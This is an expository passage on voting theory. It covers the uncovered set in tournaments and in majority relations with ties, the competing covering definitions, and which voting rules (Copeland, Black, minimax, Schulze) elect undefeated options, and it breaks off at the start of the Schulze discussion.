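In 1980, Miller defined option x as covering option y if x defeats every option that y defeats. In a tournament, x must then also defeat y, because if y defeated x, x would be one of the options that y defeats and would have to defeat itself. The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers.

Counting losses instead of victories gives the same relation. Suppose that x covers y and some z defeats x. Then y cannot defeat z, because x would have to defeat z too, so z defeats y. Everything that defeats x therefore also defeats y, and the same argument works in reverse. (The two versions can disagree when there are ties.)

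In the earlier contest between two candidates, a candidate whose platform is covered has a reason to change it. If x covers y, a candidate who switches from y to x does at least as well whatever the opponent has chosen. The switch turns a loss into a tie if the opponent has chosen x, and a tie into a win if the opponent has chosen y. A platform is uncovered if no other platform offers such a safe improvement.

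### Why some option is always uncovered

If x covers y, then x has more victories than y, because x defeats y and everything that y defeats. So nothing can cover an option that has the most victories, and with finitely many options, at least one always has the most.

Every covered option is covered by some uncovered option. We can find one by moving from the covered option to an option that covers it, and repeating this until we reach an option that nothing covers. The moves must end because each one leads to an option with more victories. The final option covers the first because covering is transitive. If x defeats everything y defeats, and y defeats everything z defeats, then x defeats everything z defeats.

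### Reaching every rival in one or two steps

An option x is uncovered if and only if, for every other option y, either x defeats y or x defeats some z that defeats y. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast called this the two-step principle.

To prove it, suppose that x is uncovered and does not defeat y. Then y defeats x but does not cover it, so x defeats some option z that y does not defeat. Since there are no ties, z defeats y. Conversely, y cannot cover x if x defeats y. Nor can y cover x if x defeats some z that defeats y, because y would have to defeat z as well.

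By this principle, if a majority prefers y to an uncovered option, that option's supporters can reply by naming an option z that defeats y and loses to their own. Supporters of a covered option have no such reply when the majority prefers the option that covers it.

In graph theory, a king is an option that reaches every other in at most two steps, where each step is a defeat. *A King for Almost Everyone* (2026) identifies the uncovered set with the set of all kings. It also reports a result by Afek, Gafni and Linial about tournaments that change. If a group compares the same options on two occasions and some of the results differ, some option still reaches each of the others, either by a direct defeat on either occasion or by a defeat on the first followed by a defeat on the second.

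### When only one option is left

The uncovered set has a single member exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner defeats every other option, so it covers them all and is the only uncovered option. Conversely, suppose x is the only uncovered option. Every covered option is covered by some uncovered option, so x covers all the others. It therefore defeats them all and is the Condorcet winner.

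The uncovered set contains only the Condorcet winner when there is one, and still contains at least one option when there is none. Moulin (1986), in *Choosing from a tournament*, adds that without a Condorcet winner, every uncovered option loses to another uncovered option.

For the proof, suppose some uncovered option x defeats all the other uncovered options but is not a Condorcet winner. Let B be the set of options that defeat x, and let w be an option in B that is uncovered when only the members of B are compared. Then w reaches everything else in B in at most two steps. It also defeats x, and x defeats everything else outside B, so w reaches those options in at most two steps too. So w is an uncovered option that defeats x, which contradicts the assumption.

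A tournament therefore cannot have exactly two uncovered options, because one of them would defeat the other. The two-assignment uncovered sets that Brandt and colleagues found so often must have come from majority relations with ties.

The result also means that, without a Condorcet winner, a majority would replace any uncovered option with another. Choosing from the set therefore does not give the stability of an undefeated option, but no other choice would either, because every option in such a tournament loses to some other option.

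### Three options and four

In Condorcet's cycle, each option defeats one rival, which defeats the other, so all three are uncovered. An example with four options in Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein's *Tournament Solutions* shows the test rejecting something:

| | defeats | reaches in two steps | cannot reach in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | d, through b | – |
| b | c, d | a, through d | – |
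| c | d | a, through d | b |
| d | a | b and c, through a | – |

Only c is covered. It defeats only d, while b defeats both c and d. Option d also has just one victory, but it is over a, which defeats b and c, so neither of them covers d.

With different labels, a profile that Moulin takes from Peter Fishburn produces this tournament:

- voter 1: b > c > d > a
- voter 2: a > b > c > d
- voter 3: d > a > b > c

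A series of majority votes can lead a group to an option that everyone ranks below the one they started with. Here, all three voters prefer b to c. But if the group starts with b, one majority would replace b with a, another would replace a with d, and a third majority would replace d with c.

A path of defeats leads from c to every other option, so the top cycle includes c. In a tournament, the top cycle is also the smallest non-empty set whose members all defeat every option outside it. The uncovered set always lies inside the top cycle, because a path of at most two defeats leads from an uncovered option to any other.

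The uncovered set can be much smaller than the top cycle. In another of Moulin's examples, each of n options defeats all those with higher numbers, except that the last defeats the first. The top cycle contains all n options, but when n is at least four, the uncovered set contains only the first, the second and the last.

### Options that everyone ranks below another

The uncovered set never includes an option that everyone ranks below another. If every voter prefers y to x, then anyone who prefers x to some z also prefers y to z. So y defeats everything that x defeats, which means y covers x.

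*A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality* (2015) proves that any majority relation can come from a profile in which, for each covered option, there is another that everyone ranks above it. If a method's choice depends only on which options defeat which, and it selects a covered option in some profile, it must select the same option in every profile with the same majority relation, including one where everyone ranks another option above it. Such a method can therefore avoid options that everyone ranks below another only by always choosing from the uncovered set.

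The new profile may need more voters than the original. The paper gives an example of a majority relation that three voters can produce, but at least five are needed to produce it with everyone ranking the covered option below the same other option. A method designed only for a committee of three might therefore select a covered option without ever selecting one that everyone ranks below the same other option.

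The argument also has little force for anyone who thinks that the size of a majority matters. Suppose that nine voters have these rankings:

- two voters: c > d > a > b
- two voters: b > a > c > d
- one voter each: b > c > d > a, a > b > c > d, d > a > b > c, c > b > a > d and d > a > c > b

The defeats are the same as before, so b still covers c, but four of the nine voters now prefer c to b. Option c loses to a and b by five votes to four and defeats d by seven to two. All the other majorities are five to four. Across the three comparisons each option faces, c gets 15 votes, a and b get 14 each, and d gets 11, so the Borda count selects c. The test rejects c because it counts a seven-to-two majority the same as a five-to-four majority.

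### Moulin's characterisation

Moulin shows why a group might want to keep every uncovered option. Moulin considers methods that select one or more options from any available set, using only the majority relation, and asks for four conditions:

- Neutrality: the method treats all options alike.
- Independence: the selection from a set depends only on the comparisons between its members.
- Condorcet consistency: if there is a Condorcet winner, the method selects it alone.
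- Expansion: if the method selects an option from each of two sets, it also selects that option from the two sets combined.

The uncovered set meets all four, and any other method that meets them must select at least every uncovered option.

Suppose x is uncovered and y is any other option. If x defeats y, the method must select x from the pair. If y defeats x, then x defeats some z that defeats y, so the three form a cycle. Nothing distinguishes the members of a cycle of three, so neutrality and independence require the method to select all of them, including x. These pairs and cycles together contain every option, so expansion requires the method to select x from the full set.

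Moulin's conditions require a method to select every uncovered option. By the result about unanimous preferences, the method must select no others if it is to avoid options that everyone ranks below another. Only the method that selects exactly the uncovered set meets both requirements.

Expansion is the condition people are most likely to question. In the four-option tournament, it forces the method to keep d, because d belongs to two cycles of three, one with a and b and the other with a and c. Someone who thinks the number of victories matters would keep only a and b, which have two each. The Copeland rule, which selects the options with the most victories, always selects uncovered options, since nothing can cover an option with the most victories. But it violates expansion, because it selects d from each cycle and not from all four options.

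Even the uncovered set can change when an option outside it is removed. Suppose that the nine voters also consider a fifth option, e. The four voters who prefer c to b and the one who ranks a > b > c > d put e just above b. The other four put e last. Then e defeats b and loses to a, c and d. Option a covers e, but c is now uncovered because it defeats e, which defeats b. If e is removed, c is covered again.

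Moulin notes that removing rejected options can shrink the selection but never add to it. One remedy is to apply the test repeatedly until it removes nothing more. In the example, the first round rejects e and the second rejects c. But Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein warn that repeated tests of this kind often violate monotonicity, which means that an option can lose its place in the selection by gaining a victory.

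### How little the test may exclude

The main objection to the uncovered set is that it may contain nearly every option. Fey proved in *Choosing from a Large Tournament* (2008) that if every possible tournament is equally likely, the probability that all the options are uncovered approaches one as the number of options grows.

The two-step principle explains why. If a coin toss decides each comparison, any particular third option gives x a two-step route to y with probability one quarter. With n options, the probability that none of the other n − 2 does so is (3/4)ⁿ⁻². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and in each pair only the loser needs such a route, so the probability that any option is covered is at most

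(n(n − 1)/2) × (3/4)ⁿ⁻².

For 50 options, this is about one in 800.

Few groups have preferences as disorderly as coin tosses. Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, therefore let the odds differ from one comparison to the next. They assume that the results are independent and that each option in a pair wins with probability at least p. As n grows, the probability that every option is uncovered still approaches one if

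p ≥ c√(log n / n), for some constant c greater than √2,

where log is the natural logarithm. A third option now provides a route from x to y with probability at least p², so the probability that none does is at most about n raised to the power −c². Since there are fewer than n² ordered pairs, the probability that some pair lacks a route is at most about n raised to the power 2 − c², which shrinks to zero when c is greater than √2.

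This threshold cannot be much lower. Saile and Suksompong also prove that if the options are ranked by strength, and a weaker option defeats a stronger one with probability at most 0.6√(log n / n), some option is almost certain to be covered. This is because the weakest option defeats so few others that one of the strongest probably defeats all of those too. With 1,000 options, the earlier threshold is about 12 per cent and this one is about 5 per cent.

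They also simulated 10,000 tournaments at each of several sizes. When either option was equally likely to win each pairwise contest, the uncovered set almost always contained every option once there were 50. When weaker options won 30 per cent of the time, it took about 100 options to reach the same result.

Choosing from a smaller set does not always narrow the options further. The minimal covering set is the smallest set such that any outside option would be covered if added to it. It always lies inside the uncovered set, but Scott and Fey (2010) prove in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments* that it also contains every option in almost all large tournaments, when every tournament is equally likely.

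The bipartisan set, which lies inside the minimal covering set, contains about half of the options. It consists of the platforms that two candidates might choose in equilibrium in the contest where they may choose at random. In a tournament, this game has exactly one equilibrium. In the four-option tournament, each candidate chooses a, b or d with equal probability and never chooses c.

All these results about large tournaments treat the comparisons as independent, which is unrealistic when voters have consistent rankings. If x defeats y and y defeats z, many voters probably prefer x to z. Brandt and Seedig (2016) write in *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions* that the results for equally likely tournaments conflict sharply with empirical studies of real preferences. They compared eleven methods using real data and more realistic models of how voters form rankings. Most of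 the methods excluded far more options than those results suggest.

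## Whether the uncovered set keeps undefeated options when there are ties

The case for the uncovered set began with tournaments, which have no ties, so an undefeated option defeats every other and is the only uncovered one. When ties are possible, whether the uncovered set keeps undefeated options depends on the definition of covering, and theorists have used several. Under the most common definitions, it keeps every undefeated option, but it can also keep options that lose to another, even when some option is undefeated.

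### Why ties split the covering relation

In a tournament, comparing two options by their losses gives the same result as comparing them by their victories. With ties, the two comparisons can give different results, because a tie is neither a loss nor a victory.

In the four-voter example, x defeats z, z defeats y, and x ties y. Nothing defeats x, so it does better than z on losses. But it does not clearly do better on victories, because z defeats y and x only ties y.

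Miller lists eight conditions that are equivalent in a tournament, and ten covering relations that differ when ties are possible. Duggan concentrates on five relations. P(x) is the set of options that defeat x, and R(x) is the set containing x and every option that defeats or ties it. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Version | x covers y if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Gillies | x defeats y, and everything that defeats x also defeats y | xPy and P(x) ⊆ P(y) |
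| Bordes | x defeats y and everything that y defeats | xPy and R(x) ⊆ R(y) |
| McKelvey | x covers y in both the Gillies and the Bordes sense | xPy, P(x) ⊆ P(y) and R(x) ⊆ R(y) |
| deep | x defeats everything that y defeats or ties, including y itself | R(x) ⊆ P(y) |
| shallow | x defeats or ties y and everything that y defeats | xRy and P(x) ⊆ R(y) |

The words and symbols in the Bordes row match because x defeats exactly the options outside R(x). If R(x) lies inside R(y), then every option outside R(y) is also outside R(x), so x defeats everything that y defeats. The same reasoning gives the wording for deep and shallow covering.

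Gillies covering comes from Donald Gillies's 1959 work on cooperative games. Georges Bordes introduced Bordes covering in 1983, and Richard McKelvey combined the two in 1986. Duggan added deep and shallow covering as upper and lower bounds on the others.

Each version of covering has its own uncovered set, which contains the options that no other option covers. Stricter versions have larger uncovered sets. Deep covering is the strictest and implies McKelvey covering, which implies both Gillies and Bordes covering, and each of these implies shallow covering. The shallow uncovered set therefore lies inside both the Gillies and Bordes sets, which lie inside the McKelvey set, which lies inside the deep set.

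In the four-voter example, x covers z in the Gillies sense because x defeats z and nothing defeats x. This leaves x and y uncovered. In the Bordes sense, z covers y because z defeats y and y defeats nothing. This leaves x and z uncovered. No option covers another in both senses, so the McKelvey set contains all three options, as does the deep set. The shallow set contains only x.

Miller regards McKelvey's definition as the most authoritative, but notes that several papers cite McKelvey and then give the Gillies or Bordes definition instead. According to Miller, Elizabeth Maggie Penn showed how much the choice of definition can matter when people divide a dollar by majority vote. The Gillies and McKelvey sets contain every division of the whole dollar, while the Bordes set contains only those in which more than half of the people receive something.

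Suppose three people vote on a proposal to give person 1 the whole dollar. It defeats no other complete division, because only person 1 could prefer it and at least one of the others would object. An equal split between persons 2 and 3 defeats the proposal and therefore covers it in the Bordes sense. But a division that gives 40 cents to person 1 and 60 cents to person 2 defeats the equal split and only ties the proposal, so the equal split does not cover the proposal in the Gillies sense.

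### Why undefeated options are uncovered

Duggan proves that every undefeated option belongs to the Gillies, Bordes, McKelvey and deep uncovered sets. Under each set's definition of covering, an option can cover x only if it defeats x, so nothing covers an undefeated option.

The argument also works for definitions of covering that don't require y to defeat x directly. In a version that Peter Fishburn introduced in 1977, y covers x if everything that defeats y also defeats x, and something defeats x but not y. Even if x and y tie, some option must defeat x for y to cover it, so an undefeated option stays in the uncovered set.

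Moulin's expansion condition also gives a reason to keep undefeated options. It requires a method that selects an option from each of two sets to select it from their union. Suppose x is undefeated. In a choice between x and any one rival, a method that treats options alike and follows majority rule must select x, either alone or tied with the rival. These pairs together make up the full set, so expansion requires the method to select x from the full set too. So anyone who accepts Moulin's conditions even when there are ties must keep every undefeated option.

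The Gillies and Bordes sets therefore have members in common whenever some option is undefeated. Without an undefeated option, they may have none in common, as Duggan shows. Suppose that there are six options with these defeats, and that all other pairs tie:

- a defeats b, b defeats c, and c defeats a
- x defeats a, y defeats b, and z defeats c
- a defeats y, b defeats z, and c defeats x

Only c defeats x, and c also defeats a, so x covers a in the Gillies sense. In the same way, y covers b and z covers c, which leaves x, y and z uncovered. But y defeats only b, and a defeats both y and b, so a covers y in the Bordes sense. Likewise, b covers z and c covers x, which leaves a, b and c uncovered. Two people who both say they choose from the uncovered set could therefore accept entirely different options.

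### Definitions that drop undefeated options

Under shallow covering, one option can cover another without defeating it. If x and y are the only options and they tie, each covers the other, because a tie is enough and neither has any victories for the other to match. The shallow uncovered set is then empty, although both options are undefeated.

The shallow uncovered set is also empty whenever two or more options are undefeated. An undefeated option defeats or ties every other option, so it covers them all in the shallow sense. Two undefeated options therefore eliminate each other and everything else. A sole undefeated option can also be eliminated. In the six-voter profile, x ties three options that form a cycle. Because x defeats nothing, a tie with x is enough for each of the three to cover it. x also covers each of them, so the set is empty. Duggan gives an example in which the set is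 empty even though every option is defeated by another: a defeats b, b defeats c, c defeats d, d defeats a, and the other pairs tie.

If a group breaks every tie in favor of one of the two tied options, the result is a tournament. The shallow uncovered set contains the options that are uncovered however the group breaks the ties, and the deep uncovered set contains those that are uncovered under at least one way of breaking them.

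The proof uses Duggan's versions of the two-step principle. An option is in the shallow set if and only if it reaches every other option in one or two defeats. It is in the deep set if and only if it reaches every other option in one or two steps, each either a defeat or a tie.

A tie-break cannot remove a defeat, so an option in the shallow set stays uncovered under every tie-break. If x is not in the shallow set, some tie-break leaves it covered. In that tie-break, x loses all its ties, and the options that x defeats lose their ties with the options that x does not defeat. This creates no new two-step route from x.

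For the deep set, the tie-break that most helps x is one where x wins all its ties, and the options that do not defeat x win their ties with the options that do. Every route of defeats and ties that x needs then becomes a route of defeats. Conversely, every route of defeats that exists after a tie-break consisted of defeats and ties before it.

An undefeated option always belongs to the deep set, because it would defeat every other option if all its ties were broken in its favor. If there are only two options and they tie, neither belongs to the shallow set, because each loses under one of the two ways to break the tie.

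Miller's 1980 article defines one option as covering another if it defeats everything that the other defeats. In a tournament, an option must defeat any option it covers, but with ties it need not, so this definition can also drop undefeated options from the uncovered set.

Suppose that one voter ranks y > z > x and another ranks x > y > z. Then y defeats z by two votes to none and x ties both, so x and y are undefeated. Since x defeats nothing, y automatically defeats everything that x defeats. By the 1980 wording, y therefore covers x, and only y remains in the uncovered set.

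With this wording, the uncovered set still contains an undefeated option in this example, but not in the six-voter profile. There x is the only undefeated option and has no victories, so each of y, z and w covers it. None of those three covers another, because each defeats a different single option. The uncovered set therefore consists of y, z and w, all of which are defeated by majorities.

Miller had intended to give another definition in the 1980 article, but Miller explains that a typographical error in a footnote changed it. A correction followed in 1983, which the printer's version spoiled again by leaving out the set-inclusion symbols. On the intended definition, y covers x if three things hold:

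- everything that defeats y also defeats x
- y defeats everything that x defeats
- y does strictly better on at least one of these counts

In the election between two candidates, this means platform y never does worse than x and sometimes does better. The definition still allows y to cover x when the two tie, so it also drops x in the example with two voters and three options. But it drops an undefeated option only when another undefeated option covers it, because anything that defeated y would also defeat x. In the six-voter profile, it keeps x. When the housemates set their thermostat, it drops 19 degrees, which defeats no other option, and keeps 18 and 20.

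Some people may welcome the exclusion of some undefeated options. *Choosing among maximals* considers a person choosing from a set in which no option is better than x₁ or x₂. Option x₁ is level with everything, while x₂ is better than every option except x₁. The paper calls x₂ a better maximal option than x₁ and proposes ways of selecting among such options. The idea resembles Barberà and Bossert's preference for undefeated options with victories. It supports choosing some undefeated options over others, but it doesn't support rejecting all of them, which the 1980 wording does in the six-voter profile.

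Other methods have the same problem. Subiza and Peris (2005), in *Condorcet choice functions and maximal elements*, point out that methods for choosing from tournaments always select the Condorcet winner when there is one, but that the usual methods can fail to select undefeated options when ties are possible. They introduce methods that select undefeated options whenever there are any, and compare them with the existing ones.

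### Uncovered options that lose to another

Every undefeated option is uncovered in the Gillies, Bordes, McKelvey and deep senses, but a defeated option can be uncovered too. If there are finitely many options, this must happen when every option is defeated, because each of the four uncovered sets has at least one member. It can also happen when an undefeated option exists.

In the six-voter profile, only x is undefeated, but all four sets contain all four options. Nothing defeats x, so nothing covers it, and x covers none of the others because it defeats none of them. Although y defeats z, it does not cover z in the Gillies sense, because w defeats y but not z. It does not cover z in the Bordes sense either, because z defeats w and y does not. The same holds for the other two defeats in the cycle.

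In the two-voter profile, the uncovered sets match the undefeated options more closely. Options x and y tie and are undefeated. Option x defeats z and w, y defeats w and ties z, and z defeats w. The Gillies, Bordes and McKelvey sets contain only x and y, because x covers z and w. But x does not cover z in the deep sense, since z ties y and x does not defeat y. The deep set therefore contains x, y and z.

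| | four-voter example | two-voter profile | six-voter profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| undefeated | x | x, y | x |
| shallow | x | none | none |
| Gillies | x, y | x, y | x, y, z, w |
| Bordes | x, z | x, y | x, y, z, w |
| McKelvey | x, y, z | x, y | x, y, z, w |
| deep | x, y, z | x, y, z | x, y, z, w |

The deep set can include an option that everyone ranks below another, as it does in the two-voter profile, where both voters prefer x to z. The Gillies, Bordes and McKelvey sets never include such an option, for the same reason as in tournaments. If everyone prefers x to z, then x defeats everything that z defeats, and everything that defeats x also defeats z. This is a good reason to prefer the McKelvey set to the deep set, unless the group wants to allow for every possible tie-break.

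A strong winner x defeats every other option, so it covers them in each of the five senses, and nothing covers x. All five uncovered sets therefore contain only x, which is also the only undefeated option. An uncovered set and the set of undefeated options can differ only when there is no strong winner.

Duggan gives a condition under which all five sets equal the set of undefeated options whenever that set is not empty. The condition, called discrimination, is meant for spaces of policies such as a plane. It requires that if another policy y ties x, some policies arbitrarily close to y defeat x. The policies that tie x then form thin boundaries instead of filling whole areas.

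Discrimination rules out undefeated policies that tie others. It requires that if a policy y ties x, some policies near y defeat x. If x is undefeated, no such policies exist, so nothing ties x and x is a strong winner. The condition fails in the earlier example with four voters, because the centre of the square is undefeated but ties other points. With finitely many options, the condition holds only if there are no ties at all.

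### The case for McKelvey's version

In *Condorcet choice correspondences for weak tournaments*, Peris and Subiza (1999) defend McKelvey's version of covering. They think a covering option should have a better record than the option it covers, and that Gillies and Bordes covering do not ensure this. In the four-voter example, x covers z in the Gillies sense although z defeats y and x only ties y. In the Bordes sense, z covers y although x defeats z and only ties y. McKelvey covering rules out both kinds of case.

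They also characterise the McKelvey set by the properties it has as a method of choice. They start with Moulin's four conditions and add three more:

- **Removal:** taking away options that the method did not select never adds to the selection. The literature calls this the Aizerman condition.
- **Two-point discrimination:** if the method selects exactly two options, they tie.
- **Condorcet dominance:** suppose that the options form three groups, A, B and C, and that the members of each group tie one another. Everything in A defeats everything in B, everything in B defeats everything in C, and everything in A defeats or ties everything in C. Then the method may select from C only if it selects from B, and from B only if it selects from A.

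The McKelvey uncovered set satisfies all seven conditions, and any other method that does so must select at least every option in that set.

The four-voter example shows why. Let group A contain x, B contain z and C contain y. The method must select something, so by Condorcet dominance it must select x. If it did not select z, it could not select y either, and x would be the only choice. But removing z would then leave x and y tied, so the method would have to select both, and the removal condition forbids adding y. So the method must select z. It cannot select only x and z, because x defeats z and two-point discrimination allows a selection of two options only if they tie. It must therefore select all three.

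The Gillies set contains x and y but not z, which violates Condorcet dominance. The Bordes set contains x and z, which violates two-point discrimination. Choosing only the undefeated option, x, violates the removal condition.

How convincing this is depends on the removal condition. In the same example, choosing the undefeated options violated a similar condition, Nash independence, but the violation seemed fairly mild because x remained acceptable throughout. To avoid such a violation, Peris and Subiza's conditions require the group to treat z as a possible choice, although three of the four voters prefer x to z and nothing defeats x. Someone who cares about stability has little reason to accept z in order to avoid a mild violation.

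A combined method selects the undefeated options if there are any and the McKelvey set otherwise. It always gives an answer, and it selects a defeated option only when every option is defeated. But in the four-voter example it selects x alone, so it too violates the removal condition. The same is true of any method that chooses only undefeated options whenever they exist and keeps both options in a tie between two: it cannot satisfy that condition.

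Peris and Subiza also consider the covering relation that Miller meant to give in 1980, which allows one option to cover another that it ties. They find that the resulting uncovered set violates both the removal condition and expansion. Expansion fails in the example with two voters and three options, where x ties y and z. The method selects x from each of these pairs but drops it when all three options are available.

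The two views agree when the McKelvey set is small. If it has one member, that option covers all the others and is a strong winner. If it has two members, x and y, they tie, by two-point discrimination, and both are undefeated. Suppose some w defeated x. Then some uncovered option would cover w. It couldn't be x, which loses to w, so it would have to be y. But y would then defeat everything that w defeats, including x, and x and y tie. So nothing defeats x, and by the same argument nothing defeats y. For instance, if a group assigning houses finds exactly two uncovered assignments in McKelvey's sense, both must be popular.

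### Platforms that candidates might choose at random

If every platform is defeated by another, a candidate in a two-candidate election can still avoid losing on average by choosing a platform at random with suitable probabilities. A tournament has only one equilibrium, and the platforms used in that equilibrium form the bipartisan set.

With ties there can be many equilibria. In *Comparison functions and choice correspondences*, Dutta and Laslier extend the bipartisan set, the uncovered set and the minimal covering set to a more general framework, in which each pair of options receives a score and x's score against y is the negative of y's score against x. The candidates' payoffs in the election are scores of this kind. Duggan reports that Dutta and Laslier use the name "essential set" for the largest set of platforms that an equilibrium strategy can use. This set is unique, although many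 equilibrium strategies may use all of it.

Every undefeated option belongs to the essential set. A candidate who always chooses an undefeated platform never gets less than 0, so always choosing it is an equilibrium strategy. A mixture of two equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game. If an equilibrium strategy left out an undefeated platform, a candidate could mix that platform in and use a larger set of platforms. The essential set is the largest set used in equilibrium, so it must include that platform.

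The essential set also lies inside the McKelvey uncovered set. Suppose y covers x in McKelvey's sense. Then y defeats x and does at least as well as x against every other platform. If both candidates used an equilibrium strategy that sometimes chose x, either could get a higher average payoff by choosing y in place of x. No such gain is possible in equilibrium, so no equilibrium strategy uses a covered platform.

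The argument fails for Gillies and Bordes covering because a platform can do worse against some opponents than the platform it covers. In the four-voter example, a candidate can choose x and y with equal probability. Against z, x wins and y loses, so the average payoff is 0, and against x or y every result is a tie. No equilibrium strategy uses z, because z would lose to x. The essential set is therefore x and y, although z covers y in the Bordes sense. The example also shows that an option in the essential set can lose to another option.

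Duggan gives examples with ten options in which the essential set shares no member with the Gillies set, or none with the Bordes set. This can happen only when every option is defeated, because an undefeated option would belong to all three sets. Duggan considers it a particular advantage of McKelvey's version that its uncovered set always contains the essential set.

The minimal covering set lies between the two. With ties, it is the smallest set in which no member covers another when only the members are compared, and any outside option added to the set is covered by some member. Peris and Subiza prove that exactly one such set exists under McKelvey covering. Under Gillies covering there may be several minimal sets, and under Bordes covering there may be several or none.

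The minimal covering set contains the essential set, so it also keeps every undefeated option. But neither set always removes the defeated options. In the six-voter profile, a candidate gets an average payoff of 0 against any platform either by always choosing x or by choosing y, z and w with equal probability. A mixture of these two strategies uses all four platforms, so the essential set and the minimal covering set both contain every option, as the McKelvey set does.

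## Which voting rules elect undefeated options, and how often it matters

Voting rules, like uncovered sets, can select defeated options alongside undefeated ones, so "electing undefeated options" can mean more than one thing. In 1977, Peter Fishburn distinguished three principles for profiles with at least one undefeated option:

- **Inclusive:** every undefeated option wins.
- **Exclusive:** only undefeated options win.
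- **Strict:** the winners are exactly the undefeated options.

If there is a strong winner, the exclusive and strict principles make it the sole winner, because nothing else is undefeated. The inclusive principle lets other options win alongside it.

A rule that always elects a single winner cannot satisfy the inclusive principle when two options are undefeated. For such rules, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) defines weak Condorcet consistency as electing a weak Condorcet winner whenever one exists, which amounts to the exclusive principle.

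### Rules that elect strong winners but not undefeated options

Copeland's rule gives an option one point for each rival it defeats and half a point for each tie, and elects the options with the most points. A strong winner gets a full point from every rival, which no other option can do, so it always wins alone.

In the six-voter profile, x gets half a point from each of its three ties. Each rival gets half a point for tying with x, one point for beating another rival and nothing for losing to the third. All four options therefore win with one and a half points each, although only x is undefeated.

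With more options, Copeland's rule can fail to elect the undefeated option. In the earlier tournament, a defeats b and c, b defeats c and d, c defeats d, and d defeats a. If we add an option x that ties all four, McGarvey's construction gives a group of voters with this majority relation. Then a and b score 2.5 points each, x scores 2, and c and d score 1.5 each. Copeland's rule elects a and b, although d defeats a and a defeats b, while x is undefeated.

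Duncan Black suggested electing the strong winner if there is one and using the Borda count otherwise. This rule can go wrong with only three options. Suppose that eight voters have these rankings:

- four voters: x > z > y
- three voters: z > y > x
- one voter: y > x > z

As in the four-voter example, x defeats z, z defeats y, and x ties y. There is no strong winner, so Black's rule uses the Borda count. With two points for a first place and one for a second, z gets 10 points, x gets 9 and y gets 5. The rule elects z, although five of the eight voters prefer x to z and no majority prefers another option to x.

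Felsenthal and Tideman wrote their paper to settle confusion in the literature about which rules that always elect strong winners also always elect weak ones. They also examined three rules that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested in this way. Fishburn's principles suggest one source of such confusion. In the six-voter profile, Copeland's rule elects the weak winner along with three options that are not weak winners, so one person could correctly report that it elects the weak winner and another that it elects options that are not weak winners.

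### Minimax elects exactly the undefeated options

Minimax, also called maximin or the Simpson–Kramer method, elects the option whose worst result is the least bad. For each option x, let

M(x) = the largest value of n(y,x) − n(x,y) among all other options y.

M(x) is the margin by which option x loses its worst comparison. It is zero if x's worst result is a tie, and negative if x defeats every other option. Minimax elects the options with the lowest M.

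An option is undefeated exactly when none of these margins is positive, so x is undefeated if and only if M(x) ≤ 0. Suppose that at least one option is undefeated. There are two cases:

- If there is a strong winner, its M is negative. Every other option loses to it and so has a positive M. Minimax elects the strong winner alone, and it is the only undefeated option.
- If there is no strong winner, every undefeated option ties at least one rival, so its M is exactly zero. Every defeated option has a positive M. Minimax therefore elects all the undefeated options and nothing else.

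Minimax thus satisfies Fishburn's strict principle. In the six-voter profile, M is 0 for x and 2 for each of the others, so x wins alone. In the housemates' thermostat vote, the settings of 18, 19 and 20 degrees each have an M of 0, so all three win.

The proof depends on using margins. A variant of minimax looks only at how many voters oppose an option in its worst comparison, whether or not it loses that comparison. If no voter is indifferent, the two versions agree, because the votes on each side always add up to the same total. Indifference can drive them apart. Suppose that six voters have these rankings, where ~ means indifference:

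- two voters: x > y ~ z
- one voter: x ~ z > y
- two voters: y > x ~ z
- one voter: y ~ z > x

Here x and y tie at three votes each, and both defeat z by two votes to one. At most two voters oppose z in any pairwise comparison, while three oppose x and three oppose y when those two are compared. The variant therefore elects z, which loses to both of the others. Minimax on margins elects x and y.

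### What minimax gives up

Minimax can elect a strong loser. Doubling the six-voter profile gives twelve voters, with x tying each rival six to six. Adding one voter who ranks y > z > w > x makes x lose to each rival by seven votes to six. The rivals still form a cycle with larger majorities: y defeats z by nine votes to four, z defeats w by nine to four, and w defeats y by eight to five. The largest margin of defeat is 1 for x, 3 for y, and 5 for z and w, so minimax elects x.

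The extra voter has turned x's ties into narrow defeats, and under minimax, a narrow defeat is only slightly worse than a tie. Anyone who rejects x now has to explain why a single vote should matter so much, or else may doubt that x deserved to win before the thirteenth voter arrived. *The Schulze Method of Voting* reports J.H. Smith's criticism that minimax can choose an option from outside a group whose members each defeat every option outside it, as y, z and w do here. Other critics object to how minimax handles clones and reversed ballots, the problems discussed earlier.

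The case for minimax is stronger when there are only three options. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) studies the no-show paradox, in which voters get a better result by staying at home. It considers rules that always elect a strong winner if there is one, and whose results do not change when every voter is replaced by the same number of copies. With three options, only refinements of minimax avoid the paradox among these rules. A refinement elects one or more of the minimax winners and no other option, so by the proof above it elects only undefeated options whenever there are any. A group that wants such a rule and does not want to reward abstention must therefore also accept the exclusive principle.

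It need not accept the inclusive one. The same paper defends two refinements, Nanson's rule and leximin. Leximin settles a tie between minimax winners by comparing their second-worst margins. If x ties both y and z, and y defeats z, minimax elects x and y. Leximin elects only y, because y's second-worst result is a victory while x's is another tie. Leximin therefore favours undefeated options with victories, as Barberà and Bossert recommend.

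*Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (2025) proves that with four voters, no rule that must name a single winner can always select a weak Condorcet winner and also satisfy global independence of irrelevant alternatives. Conditions of this kind limit how much opinions about other options may affect the choice between two.

In the four-voter example, only x is undefeated, but because x and y tie, changes in how voters rank z can make y the winner instead. Suppose the two voters who rank x > z > y change to x > y > z and z > x > y, and the other two, who rank y > x > z and z > y > x, both change to y > z > x. Nobody has changed their mind about x and y, which still tie. But y now defeats z and z defeats x, each by three votes to one, so only y is undefeated. This can't happen with strong winners. If x defeats every other option, it still defeats y as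 long as voters keep their rankings of those two, so y cannot become a strong winner.

### The Schulze method and cycles among the losers

The Schulze method always keeps undefeated options among its potential winners because of how it compares chains of pairwise results. Each link in a chain can be a victory, a tie or a defeat, and the strength of a chain from x to y is the margin of its weakest link. Option x is a potential winner if, for every other option y, the strongest chain from x to y is at least as strong as the strongest chain from y to x.

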